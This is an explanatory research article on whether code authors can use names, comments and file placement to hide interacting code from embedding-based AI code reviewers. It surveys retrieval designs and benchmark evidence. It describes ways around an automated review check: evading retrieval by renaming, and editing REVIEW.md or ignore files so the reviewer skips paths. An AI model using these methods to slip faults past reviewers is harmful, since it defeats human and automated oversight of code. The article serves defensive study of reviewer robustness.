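# Can names, comments and layout hide related code from an embedding-based code reviewer?

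## How does a language-model reviewer choose which code to read?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the codebase. Language models now do a good part of this reading. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's own tool, Copilot, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site by March 2026. A language-model reviewer receives a pull request (a proposed change with a title and a description), reads the changed lines (the diff), and comments on whatever looks wrong.

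A reviewer often needs to read more than the diff. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,505 verified review comments on 200 pull requests from 50 popular repositories. Engineers marked how much code a reviewer would need to make each comment. The diff was enough for 754 comments, and 518 needed the rest of the file. The other 233, about 15%, needed repository-wide context, such as the contents of other files. That share may well be too low, because 1,114 of the comments were originally generated by language-model reviewers, and the count excludes faults spanning two files that nobody found.

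A large codebase does not fit in a prompt, and filling the prompt to its limit seems to work badly. Azriel (2025), in *Scaling AI feedback onto Codebase Context*, reported that very long prompts worked well for writing new code but poorly for review (Azriel's company, Baz, sells a retrieval-based reviewer, so it has an interest in the point). Developers therefore set a context budget, which limits how many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) or pieces of code the prompt may hold and leaves out nearly all of a large repository. Sourcegraph's *Lessons from building AI coding assistants* describes a fixed maximum number of tokens and a time limit for retrieval. CodeRabbit, which sells a review tool, gives its models about as much context as code under review, and that context also includes tickets, past pull requests and the output of other checkers.

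A program called the retriever picks what else the model reads. Many retrievers pick by similarity, comparing numerical summaries of the code's text. Since the code's author writes that text, could they use names, comments and file layout to keep two pieces of code that work together from appearing in the same prompt? Would keyword search, or following the program's calls and data, prevent this? No published experiment appears to test exactly these questions, so the answer has to draw on measurements of code retrieval, geometry and program analysis, and some of its steps are inference.

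### Two functions with a fault between them

Suppose a file-storage service lets its customers choose how many days it keeps their files.

```python
# settings/form.py
def save_retention(form, store):
    # a blank field means "keep files for ever"
    store["retention_days"] = int(form.get("days") or 0)

# jobs/cleanup.py
def nightly_cleanup(store, files, today):
    limit = store["retention_days"]
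    for f in files:
        if (today - f.created).days >= limit:
            f.delete()
```

Each function is fine on its own. The first, in the settings form, turns a blank field into 0, and the comment explains that a blank field means no limit. The second, in the cleanup job, deletes every file that has reached the limit. When both run, a customer who left the field blank to keep everything loses every file that night. A careful reader who saw only the cleanup job might ask what 0 means, but one who saw only the settings form would find little to object to.

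Each of the two functions is a code unit, a piece of code that a retriever stores and returns as one item (usually a function, a class or a chunk of a file). They are cooperating units because their combined effect depends on both. They interact through shared data, and neither calls the other.

If one pull request adds both functions, the diff contains both and the reviewer may not need retrieval. A tool that splits up a large diff can still separate them; in AACR-Bench, the reviewer works through the diff one block of changed lines at a time. A harder but common case is when the cleanup job has been in the repository for two years and today's pull request changes only the settings form.

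### One review, step by step

Merlin's *RAG Pipeline*, the documentation of a small review tool, describes the simplest version of the process. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant text and adding it to the prompt. Half of the work happens before any review begins.

The tool first splits the source files into code units, using rules that differ between tools. *Semantic & agentic search*, a documentation page for the code editor Cursor, describes splitting at functions, classes and logical blocks. A neural model then converts the text of each unit into a vector, called an embedding. Units that the model treats as similar get vectors that lie close together. *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* (Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina, 2026) compares 17 such models, whose vectors range from 768 numbers for CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, to 4,096 for Code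 Llama.

The model processes each unit separately. When it computes the vector for `save_retention`, the input does not include the text of `nightly_cleanup`, so the relation between them can affect the vector only through words in `save_retention`. Some pipelines add text to the code at this point. NVIDIA describes one by the review company Qodo that adds a natural-language description to make the code's purpose easier for a model to identify.

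Tools compute the vectors in advance because the computation is slow. On a desktop workstation, Venuta and colleagues measured 105 kilobytes of code a second for CodeBERT and 2 kilobytes a second for Nomic Embed Code, a model with 7 billion parameters. At those speeds, a 100-megabyte repository takes about 16 minutes with CodeBERT and about 14 hours with Nomic Embed Code. Repeating this after every edit would be too slow, so Cursor keeps old vectors and computes new ones only for chunks whose content has changed.

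The second half begins when a pull request arrives. The changed unit becomes the seed unit, from which the retriever starts its search for context. Merlin embeds each chunk of the diff and looks for the nearest stored vectors. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

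Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It depends only on their directions, because their lengths cancel. Venuta and colleagues also tried straight-line distance, and cosine similarity matched it or did slightly better in every configuration.

Three short vectors show how the ranking goes. The numbers are invented, and real vectors are far longer. Let the seed, `save_retention`, be *s* = (3, 4, 0). Let another function in the settings folder, `save_theme`, which stores the customer's choice of colours, be *t* = (4, 3, 0). Let `nightly_cleanup` be *c* = (0, 3, 4). All three have length 5, so

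$$\cos(s,t)=\frac{12+12+0}{25}=0.96,\qquad \cos(s,c)=\frac{0+12+0}{25}=0.48.$$

The colour function ranks first by a wide margin. It is another short function that copies a form field into a store, but it is unrelated to the fault.

The retriever now returns only the *k* highest-ranking units, which is called top-k retrieval. The *k* can be small. Ollama Code Review, a small editor extension, retrieves up to five snippets by default and drops any that score under 0.65, according to its documentation, *RAG-Enhanced Reviews*. Zhang and colleagues allowed three in their embedding test. Under the 0.65 rule, the cleanup job would be excluded even if the repository held no other code.

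Without such a cut-off, the competition decides. The rank of the cleanup job is

$$\text{rank}(c)=1+\#\{u:\cos(s,u)>\cos(s,c)\},$$

where *u* runs over the other stored units, and (ties aside) the job enters the prompt only if its rank is *k* or better. A service with a dozen functions that each save one form field could fill all five places before the retriever reached it. The same score of 0.48 might be ample in a small repository and useless in a large one.

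The reviewer could still find the pair if a later pull request changes the cleanup job, because that function then becomes the seed. The cosine between the two functions is the same in both directions, but the cleanup job has different neighbours, so `save_retention` might rank third or three-hundredth on its list.

In the last step, the tool puts the retrieved units into the prompt next to the diff, and the model writes its findings. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that write code rather than review it, expresses the basic design in two equations: *C* = *M*ᵣ(*q*) and *y* = *M*_g(*q*, *C*). The retriever *M*ᵣ uses the query *q* to select the context *C*, and the generator *M*_g produces the output *y* from *q* and *C*. In review, *q* is the diff and *y* is the list of findings. The second equation does not include the rest of the repository,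 so anything outside *q* and *C* can affect the findings only if the model guesses at it.

### Why reranking cannot bring back a missed unit

Many retrieval systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the units a first search has returned. In the design that Venuta and colleagues describe, the reranker takes the seed and one candidate as a single input. It could detect that both functions in the toy pair use the key `retention_days`, the sort of connection that separate embeddings may lose. However, the model must run once for every candidate. Reranking all the units in a repository of 50,000 would take 50,000 runs for each seed, whereas the first search needs one run to embed the seed and then only arithmetic.

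The fast search runs first and cuts the repository to a short list of, say, 50 units. The reranker sorts those 50, and the best five go to the reviewer. If the cleanup job came 51st in the first search, even a perfect reranker couldn't pass it to the reviewer. Venuta and colleagues call the first stage the main bottleneck in the pipeline for this reason. Their benchmark tests a different task, finding code that does the same job as the query, so their precision figures may not carry over to cooperating units. But the short list limits the reranker in both tasks, because the reranker can only choose from the units on it.

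A longer list helps a little. A list of 200 candidates includes the unit ranked 51st but still leaves out the one ranked 201st. The reviewer can find a unit that isn't on the list only through a new search from a different starting point, a keyword match, or a link in the program itself.

### What the author can and cannot change

Semantic camouflage means choosing names, comments and layout so that pieces of code that work together look unrelated to a retriever that ranks by similarity. The code's author can name functions and variables freely, write or leave out comments, and decide which file and folder each function goes in. How much retrieval depends on these choices has to be measured, and it varies a good deal between embedding models.

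The program must keep working, which limits what an author can change. An author who renames the key `retention_days` in the settings form must also rename it in the cleanup job, or the job stops finding the value. Replacing an identifier everywhere it refers to the same thing is called consistent renaming, and it leaves the two functions with a word in common. An author who moves a function to another file must also update the code that imports it.

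We assume that the code's author does not control the retriever's embedding model, cutting rules, value of *k*, or prompt. In actual products this is only partly true, because some settings are stored in the repository. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a file, `REVIEW.md`, whose text is added to every reviewing agent's instructions with the highest priority. The file can list paths on which the reviewer should post no findings. Cursor excludes from its index any file that matches a pattern in the repository's ignore files. An author who can edit such files unnoticed does not need to camouflage code. The assumption therefore holds only where a team treats changes to these files as changes to the reviewer and has a person check them.

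A further assumption, often too optimistic, is that the reviewer will notice the fault once both units are in the prompt. In the main results of AACR-Bench, the best combination of model and retrieval method found only 47% of the known issues. But a reviewer that never receives the second unit fails earlier and for a different reason, so that failure needs a different fix.

The author's intention does not affect how a retriever ranks code. The cleanup job ranks 51st whether the author chose the names innocently or to hide it, so a team can study the problem with ordinary bugs.

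### How current tools gather context

Vendors' documentation from 2025 and 2026 describes varied designs and a move away from the one-shot pipeline. These descriptions don't include independent measurements of what ends up in the prompt, and they go out of date quickly.

Two small tools, Merlin and Ollama Code Review, choose code mainly by using embeddings. Ollama Code Review falls back on a form of word matching if the user has no embedding model installed. Among the larger vendors, Qodo's *RAG Context Enrichment* describes a feature that searches indexed repositories for relevant code segments. The feature is for enterprise customers of Qodo Merge, but Qodo now points new users to that product's successor, Qodo Review.

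Greptile uses a code graph, which maps files, functions, classes and variables and the calls, imports and uses that link them. According to Greptile's *Graph-based Codebase Context*, the tool builds the graph once and queries it for every file under review to find what a changed function calls, what calls it, and which variables it reads. This is structural retrieval, which finds code through program relations and doesn't directly use similarity in wording. For the toy pair, retrieval would depend on whether the graph records that both functions use the same entry in the store, since neither function calls the other.

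CodeRabbit uses hybrid retrieval, meaning that it combines several methods. CodeRabbit (2025) describes a graph of definitions and references, supplemented with files that have often changed together, and an embedding index of functions, classes, tests and earlier pull requests. The tool can also write small search scripts to check a claim against the code before it posts a comment. The history of joint changes is an interesting addition because it reflects what developers did rather than how the current code is worded.

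The best-known products now let the model search for related code itself. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced in March that Copilot calls tools to gather related code, directory structure and references as it needs them. In June GitHub (2026) replaced its custom tools with standard ones: `grep` and `rg`, which search file contents for a text pattern, `glob`, which finds files by name, and `view`, which opens them. The title of GitHub's account of this switch, *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*, suggests that the choice of tools affected the quality of reviews.

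Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, developed in a similar way. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, the first version ran eight passes over the diff, each with the changes in a different order, and kept the bugs that more than one pass had found. In autumn 2025 the company replaced this with an agent that decides what to investigate further and fetches most of its context while it works. Kaplan found that even small changes to the agent's tools had a large effect on results. Anthropic's product uses several agents, which examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel. Its account of how reviews work mentions neither an embedding index nor a graph.

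A searching agent can read code beyond a single list of *k* units. If it sees `retention_days` in the settings form, it can search the repository for that string and find the cleanup job, whatever the cosine similarity between the two functions. But it has to choose to run that search, and it has to stop searching at some point. The agent may also use embeddings itself. Cursor's general coding agent, which is separate from Bugbot, uses similarity search to find a starting point when it has no exact name to look for, then uses `grep` to trace references from there.

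## Is code that works together also close together in embedding space?

Code that works together is often not close together in embedding space. Embedding models for code learn largely from descriptions of code, so functions with similar descriptions get similar vectors. Two functions can depend on each other and still have quite different descriptions. Programmers would still call them "related", a word they also use for at least two other things.

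### Three ways for code to be related

Two functions can do the same thing. Both of these add up the sizes of some files, with few words in common:

```python
def total_size(files):
    return sum(f.size for f in files)

def add_up(items):
    n = 0
    for x in items:
        n += x.size
    return n
```

Two functions can also be about the same subject and do different things. Here the first checks whether a file has expired, and the second writes a notice to the customer:

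```python
def is_expired(f, today, limit):
    return (today - f.created).days >= limit

def expiry_notice(f, limit):
    return f"{f.name} expires after {limit} days"
```

The remaining relation is dependence, where one function's effect depends on what another does. `save_retention` and `nightly_cleanup` from the file-storage service are related this way. They also share a subject and the key `retention_days`, which should bring their vectors somewhat closer.

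A reviewer looking for a fault between two functions needs to know which code depends on which, but embeddings seem to be best at matching code by subject. *EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tested whether they also capture behaviour. Its benchmark has 939 Python tasks, each with a description, a correct function and up to four buggy copies of that function, each with one small edit, such as a wrong comparison. The best of 23 embedding set-ups ranked a correct function in the top ten for every description, but ranked one first for only 33.1% of them. Picking at random between the correct function and its buggy copies would be right about 20% of the time. Because the benchmark deliberately includes these copies, the 33.1% does not estimate how often an ordinary search would rank a correct function first.

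Standard benchmarks give developers little reason to improve how well embeddings capture dependence between pieces of code. *COIR* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) assembles ten datasets for testing code retrieval. The right result for a query may be a function's summary, an equivalent program in another language, or the answer to a programming question. None of the ten tests retrieval of the code that a given function calls or shares data with. The closest task splits a function in two and uses the first part to search for the second. Those parts depend on each other, but they usually share parameters and local variables too. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) tests retrieval of code that does the same thing and of code by the same author, but not of code linked by dependence.

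### What contrastive training rewards

Developers commonly train embedding models for search with contrastive learning. They give the model pairs that belong together (positives) and pairs that don't (negatives), and adjust it until the positives score higher. For code, a positive pair is often a function and its docstring, the short description a programmer writes inside the function. Public code contains many of these pairs, so nobody has to label them by hand.

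The usual training objective is the InfoNCE loss, which *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) credits to van den Oord and colleagues. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, gives the version that its experiments use. A batch holds *N* pairs of a description *q* and a code unit *c*. The loss for pair *i* is

$$\mathcal L_i=-\log p_i,\qquad p_j=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

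where *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between description *i* and code unit *j*. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and CLARC uses 0.05. The loss is small when the matching unit scores well above the rest of the batch. The other *N* − 1 units serve as negatives merely because they belong to other descriptions.

Take an invented batch of three, with the description "Save the customer's retention setting". Let its cosine be 0.60 with `save_retention`, 0.50 with the colour function `save_theme`, and 0.40 with `nightly_cleanup`. Dividing by 0.05 gives 12, 10 and 8, so the three shares *p* are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the loss is 0.14. Differentiating the loss shows what training does next:

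$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_i}{\partial s_{ii}}=\frac{p_i-1}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{p_j}{\tau}\quad(j\neq i).$$

Training lowers the loss by raising the matching score and lowering every other score in proportion to its share. It pushes `save_theme` away about seven times as hard as it pushes `nightly_cleanup`, but it still pushes `nightly_cleanup` away, even though a reviewer would need that function.

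This loss indirectly rewards placing functions with shared behaviour close together. Suppose two functions in different projects both have the docstring "Return the total size of the files", and each has a cosine of 0.9 with it. Each then lies about 26 degrees from the docstring's vector, so the functions are at most 52 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. The loss similarly rewards placing functions with a shared subject close together, because descriptions of one subject use similar words and the model places similar texts near each other.

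The training loss doesn't account for whether one function depends on another. If a batch of 1,000 is drawn at random from a million functions, the chance that it includes a particular function that works with a given one is about 0.1%. Training therefore doesn't directly move most pairs of functions that work together closer or further apart. Their vectors end up close only if their code or docstrings use similar vocabulary. This follows from the loss and the way the training pairs are built, but nobody appears to have measured it in isolation.

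Fine-tuning on one company's code could push related code further apart in embedding space. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that large batches and narrow domains tend to produce false negatives, relevant items that training treats as irrelevant. A single repository is a narrow domain. Many developers also pick hard negatives, which resemble the query but don't match it, because the model learns little from easy ones. A function that works with the query code and shares some of its vocabulary would often qualify as a hard negative.

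### Distance without any attempt to hide

Units that work together can therefore be far apart in embedding space even when nobody has tried to disguise the code. *LIBRA* (2026) reports examples among software tools that an AI agent can call. For one request, embedding search ranked the tool `GetNPR2` first, but that tool needs the output of `SELFIEStoSMILES`, which ranked 169th. In another example, `phone.update_alarm` ranked first and `phone.login`, which has to run before it, ranked 28th. *LIBRA* attributes these gaps to the tools doing different jobs. The examples are hand-picked and the ranks are relative to the user's request, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

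The same thing happens inside repositories. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a code-writing task that needed a helper function, `normpath`. AlignCoder, a similarity-based system, returned its five best matches and left out `normpath` because it scored below the fifth match's 0.792.

Any test of semantic camouflage has to first measure how often the retriever misses cooperating pairs in ordinary code. The natural measure is pair recall, the share of known cooperating pairs that appear together in at least one reviewer prompt. Suppose a retriever misses 45 of 100 pairs in ordinary code and 60 after someone has disguised them. Pair recall falls from 55% to 40%, so the disguise accounts for 15 of the 60 misses. Because undisguised pairs can also have low similarity, low similarity between two cooperating units is poor evidence that anyone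 meant to hide them.

### Retrievers tested on real dependencies

One way to help is to add the dependence to the text that the model embeds. Fehr, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2025) did this in *CoRet* with the call graph, the map of which functions call which. They started from CodeSage Small, an embedding model with 130 million parameters, and attached to each code unit the text of a function it calls. Then they trained the model to find the code that developers had changed to resolve a GitHub issue. They took up to 1,024 negative examples at a time from the same repository as the issue. Using 1,024 instead of eight raised recall in the top 20 by almost ten percentage points.

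Their main score, perfect recall, counts an issue only if the retriever returns every unit that needed changing, which is close to what a reviewer of cooperating code needs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, perfect recall in the top five was 34% for the original model and 52% after training without the call graph. Adding the call graph raised it to 54%, but attaching random code from the same file also gave 54%, so this comparison is little evidence that the calls themselves help. On a second set, where fixes more often span several files, the call graph raised perfect recall in the top 20 from 41% to 47%, while random code from the same file lowered it to 38%. However, the second set has only 34 issues, so the six-point gain amounts to about two issues.

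The queries in these tests are issue reports written by people, so the tests measure whether a retriever can find both units from a description of the problem. A reviewer starting from one changed function doesn't have that description. The trained model also relied on file paths. Its recall in the top five fell from 53% to 42% without them, perhaps partly because 26% of the issues name a file that needs changing.

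Fehr and colleagues also counted how often calls link the units that developers change together. Among the SWE-bench Verified issues that required changes to several units, only 38% had at least two changed units linked in the call graph, while 82% had at least two in the same file. Some of the unlinked units may share data, and others may have needed the same correction. A retriever that follows only direct calls would miss many of these connections.

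In *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well retrievers find dependencies. The query was a Python function's signature, plus its docstring if it had one, and the correct results were the functions, classes and variables that the finished function uses. They compared three retrievers: embeddings from UniXcoder, a code model from 2022; BM25, a lexical method that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight; and a retriever they trained to recognise dependencies. The table gives the percentage of true dependencies that each found on two benchmarks, RepoExec (355 tasks) and DevEval (1,825 tasks).

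| Benchmark | Retriever | Functions | Classes | Variables | All |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RepoExec | BM25 | 65 | 67 | 32 | 54 |
| RepoExec | UniXcoder embeddings | 70 | 52 | 38 | 55 |
| RepoExec | Trained on dependencies | 94 | 89 | 92 | 92 |
| DevEval | BM25 | 72 | 66 | 32 | 57 |
| DevEval | UniXcoder embeddings | 76 | 52 | 35 | 52 |
| DevEval | Trained on dependencies | 87 | 92 | 88 | 89 |

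Both similarity methods missed nearly half of the dependencies in code that nobody had disguised. They did worst on variables, which suggests they would also struggle with pairs like the settings form and the cleanup job, which interact only through data. These figures may overstate the problem for direct calls in code review, because the query left out the function's body, while a reviewer's seed unit includes the body and the names of the functions it calls. A newer model than UniXcoder might also do better.

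The third retriever works like a reranker and estimates the probability that the query's function uses a given candidate. Le-Anh and colleagues first tried contrastive training on the same data, but it failed to converge. They think this happened because two functions may both be dependencies of one query while only one of them is a dependency of another query, so training pulls their vectors together and then apart. This is plausible but unproven, since with enough dimensions one function's vector can lie near both queries and the other's near only one. Failed attempts with a single model don't rule out an embedding that captures dependence.

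The method looks for code that the function uses directly, so it searches only the function's own file and the files imported there. In the toy pair, `settings/form.py` doesn't import `jobs/cleanup.py`, so the retriever would never consider the cleanup job, however well it recognises dependencies.

Similar but useless code also takes up room in the prompt. In *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the ten chunks that a word-overlap retriever returned for each completion task and measured how much each chunk changed a model's probability of writing the correct code. Only 15% of the chunks helped noticeably, 5.6% did harm, and the rest made little difference.

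The choice of retriever matters most when the reviewer has room for only a few snippets. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) includes a task where the goal is to find the code that needs changing, given a failure trace, the record of where a program broke. Searching with a map of the repository's structure put 45% of the right code in the top five results, compared with 24% for the best embedding model there, Qwen3-8B. In the top 20, the figures were 84% and 80%.

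### Vulnerabilities that span functions

*VulEval* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests a narrower version of the problem. The researchers collected 4,196 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They extracted the functions that call the code changed by each fix and the functions that code calls, 347,533 dependencies in all. They labelled 9,538 of these as related to a vulnerability because the fix had changed them too. They then compared how well random choice, four lexical methods and two embedding models identified the labelled dependencies.

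Wen and colleagues conclude that lexical methods do better, but the difference is small. With a random split of the data, the best lexical method, Jaccard similarity (the overlap between two sets of words), found 37.3% of the labelled dependencies with its first choice. CodeBERT embeddings found 36.7%, more than BM25 did. In the top five, Jaccard similarity found 71.1%, CodeBERT 68.8% and random choice 68.7%. Random choice does so well because the candidates all come from the call graph and are often few. The test therefore shows that similarity adds little to a list of callers and callees. It doesn't measure how often a similarity search through the whole repository would find the right function.

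Better retrieval modestly improved detection. ChatGPT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 12.0% with only the target function, 12.7% with the retriever's choice of dependencies added, and 14.3% with the labelled dependencies added. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of how current reviewers perform.

Later work has mostly kept the call graph but changed how to select functions from it. *Context-Enhanced Vulnerability Detection Based on Large Language Model* (2025) compares five policies for including the functions that a target calls: all of them, those with security-sensitive operations, the three most similar, three at random, and a spread across levels of the call graph. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) extracts callers and callees with a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, and keeps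 the five most similar of each. If a function has more than five callers, selecting by similarity can still exclude a relevant one.

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) uses a language model instead of similarity to judge which callers, callees and global variables matter for security. Including global variables brings the method closer to covering the toy pair, but `store` wouldn't count as a global variable because both functions receive it as an argument.

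None of these designs tests whether an embedding search of the whole repository finds the other half of a vulnerability, but the labels for such a test are getting better. *VulnGym* (2026) notes that VulEval and a later benchmark, JITVul, don't record the chain of code through which a vulnerability runs. It provides human-checked chains that cross modules. Researchers could use these to measure how often a retriever puts the whole chain into one prompt.

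## How much does finding code depend on its names, comments and placement?

Embedding-based search depends heavily on the names and comments in code, at least when the query is a description in English. Two studies replaced the names in code without changing what the code does, and every embedding model they tested got worse at finding it. The losses ranged from a few percentage points to most of a model's accuracy. There is less evidence on placement, and it is more mixed.

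### Taking the words out of Python functions

Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025), in *SACL*, used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each exercise pairs an English description with a correct solution. The description is the query, and the retriever has to find the solution. They ran the searches on five versions of the code:

- the original code
- code without docstrings and comments
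- code without docstrings and comments, and with placeholders for function names
- code without docstrings and comments, and with placeholders for variable names
- code without docstrings and comments, and with placeholders for both kinds of name

Judging by the examples in the paper, the cleanup job from the file-storage service would look roughly like this in the last version:

```python
def func_0(var_0, var_1, var_2):
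    var_3 = var_0["retention_days"]
    for var_4 in var_1:
        if (var_2 - var_4.created).days >= var_3:
            var_4.delete()
```

Even the most heavily stripped version keeps some words that hint at the code's purpose, including the key `retention_days` and the method `delete`. In one of the paper's own examples, the text "Linear Sequence" remains after stripping.

The main measure is Recall@1, which for these exercises is the share of queries whose correct solution ranks first. With the original code, the embedding model GIST-large scored close to 100% on both collections. Without docstrings and comments it scored 98.8% on HumanEval and 62.4% on MBPP. Replacing function names as well brought it down to 54.3% and 22.0%, and replacing variable names too left 18.9% and 9.0%. (One sentence in the paper gives the fall from 54.3% to 18.9% as the effect of function names alone. In the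 results table, the lower figure is for code that has lost its variable names too.)

The near-perfect starting scores probably overstate the retriever's ability. Gupta and colleagues follow the evaluation method of *CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024), which built each stored document by joining an exercise's description to its solution. If Gupta and colleagues used the same documents, the retriever's task in the first search was to find a text that contained the query. In *CodeRAG-Bench*, even BM25, which only scores shared words, got 100 out of 100 on HumanEval and 98.6 on MBPP.

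HumanEval queries also include the function's signature, so replacing the function's name destroys an exact match. MBPP queries share fewer words with the code, so the fall on MBPP from 62.4% to 9.0%, measured with docstrings already removed, is probably the study's fairest estimate of how much names matter.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that models learn to rely on shared words because docstrings share so many words with the functions they are paired with in training. Word overlap on MBPP fits this explanation. Once the names were removed, the correct solution shared fewer words with the query on average than the best-matching wrong solution did.

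### When only one function loses its names

In the first experiment, every solution in the collection had lost its names, as in a repository where nobody chooses meaningful ones. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues stripped the names from only the correct solution and left its competitors unchanged. This is closer to semantic camouflage, because someone who wanted to disguise one function would leave the rest of the repository as it was.

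The table gives the mean rank of the correct solution on HumanEval, with a rank of 1 being perfect. Docstrings and comments are also removed in every row. The OpenAI model is text-embedding-3-small.

| Names replaced | GIST-large, all code stripped | GIST-large, only the answer stripped | OpenAI small, all code stripped | OpenAI small, only the answer stripped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
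| Variables | 1.35 | 5.18 | 2.23 | 22.48 |
| Functions | 8.05 | 20.29 | 1.74 | 1.95 |
| Both | 87.18 | 288.27 | 25.92 | 96.98 |

Stripping only the answer made its mean rank more than three times as bad for both models in the last row. This can happen because rank also depends on the competitors, which still contain any words they happen to share with the query. Removing names from all the code tends to lower the competitors' scores too.

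Gupta and colleagues interpret the result as a bias towards well-documented code, even when the documentation is irrelevant. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they removed words from the correct answer and did not add irrelevant documentation to the wrong ones. Chance overlap between the query and names in the wrong answers could produce the same ranks without any general preference for documentation.

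The two models also rely on different names. Replacing only function names hurts GIST-large much more than OpenAI's small model, while replacing only variable names hurts the OpenAI model more. For both models, replacing both kinds of name does far more damage than the sum of the separate effects. One kind of name seems to compensate for the loss of the other. A test with one embedding model, or one kind of renaming, therefore may not predict how a team's own retriever behaves.

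The significance of a mean rank of 288 depends on how many solutions the retriever searched. The paper's appendix lists 164 exercises for HumanEval and 974 for MBPP but doesn't give the size of the search pool. A mean rank of 288 is impossible among 164 candidates, so the pool must have been larger than HumanEval alone. Wang and colleagues' pool combines the two collections, for about 1,100 solutions. If Gupta and colleagues used the same pool, a random order would give a mean rank of about 550, and both models still did clearly better than chance on fully stripped answers.

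A mean rank can also hide a wide spread. With all the code stripped, GIST-large put 42.7% of the HumanEval solutions in its top ten, but the mean rank was 87, so the remaining solutions must have had a mean rank of about 150. Stripping left many functions easy to find and pushed others far down the list. For a reviewer with room for five snippets, the share of answers in the top five matters more than the mean. That share was 34.1% with all the code stripped. The paper doesn't report it for the experiment that stripped only the answer.

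### Rerankers and added descriptions

Gupta and colleagues found that two language models used as rerankers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also became less accurate when names and other text were removed from the code, even though a reranker reads the query and the code together. They gave each model the correct solution and the 50 solutions that had ranked highest in a search of the original code, and asked it to pick the most relevant one. Accuracy fell most when function names or all the text were removed.

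This test was easier than real use because the list always included the correct solution, which a real first search might miss. But both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better on code without meaningful names.

Language models can recover some of the missing meaning if they first describe what the code does. Gupta and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write a description of under 100 words for each solution that the search returned. They then combined two similarity scores, one between the query and the code and the other between the query and the description:

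$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{code}}+\alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{description}}.$$

With α set to 0.7, the description counted for more than the code. One query asked for a function that returns a string of integers separated by spaces. The correct function scored 0.486 on its stripped code, while an unrelated function that checks whether a sequence is linear scored 0.540. Their descriptions scored 0.726 and 0.559, respectively. The combined scores were about 0.654 and 0.554, and the correct function moved from 18th place to first.

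On fully stripped code, the descriptions raised Recall@1 from 18.9% to 31.7% on HumanEval and from 9.0% to 18.4% on MBPP. These gains suggest that the code still contains much of the information but that the embedding doesn't use it. However, this version can't recover solutions that the first search missed. The share of HumanEval answers in the top ten rose only from 42.7% to 46.3%.

### Names in C and C++ projects

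Short Python exercises are very different from a working codebase. *CLARC*, the C and C++ benchmark mentioned earlier, uses functions from 45 popular GitHub projects. Language models wrote most of its 1,245 evaluation queries, with instructions to describe a function's purpose without using its name or its variables' names. This avoids the worst problem with the Python tests, where a query could share whole phrases with the stored text.

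The benchmark sorts its functions into three groups by what they depend on. The 526 functions in Group 1 need only the standard library. The 469 in Group 2 also use types defined in the project, such as a custom data structure. The 250 in Group 3 call helper functions, which are other functions in the project.

Each function comes in three main versions: one with its original names, one with neutral names such as `func_a` and `class_d`, which still indicate what kind of thing they refer to, and one with random strings as names. The table gives Recall@1 as a percentage for the first two groups.

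| Embedding model | Group 1, original | Group 1, neutral | Group 1, random | Group 2, original | Group 2, neutral | Group 2, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Voyage-code-3 | 81.0 | 76.1 | 72.7 | 85.9 | 68.2 | 56.8 |
| OASIS | 79.9 | 76.6 | 70.1 | 81.0 | 56.5 | 46.6 |
| Nomic Embed Code | 80.0 | 76.4 | 63.4 | 86.1 | 54.8 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI large | 71.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 71.9 | 25.0 | 19.2 |
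| CodeT5+ | 47.3 | 29.7 | 20.6 | 35.8 | 10.7 | 6.5 |

For functions that need only the standard library, the best models barely depend on meaningful names. Voyage-code-3, a commercial model built for code, lost about eight points even when random strings replaced the names. On functions with custom types, it lost 29 points, and OpenAI's general-purpose text-embedding-3-large lost 53. Three models with similar scores on the original Group 2 code (Voyage-code-3, Nomic Embed Code and OASIS) differed by as much as 22 points on random names, so a good score on ordinary code is a poor predictor of how well a model handles renamed code.

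The drop looks smaller if a tool returns several results. With random names, Voyage-code-3 still put 86.0% of the Group 2 functions in its top five, compared with 99.6% for the original code. For OpenAI's large model, the share fell from 95.5% to 38.5%. Both would do worse in a repository with tens of thousands of units to search.

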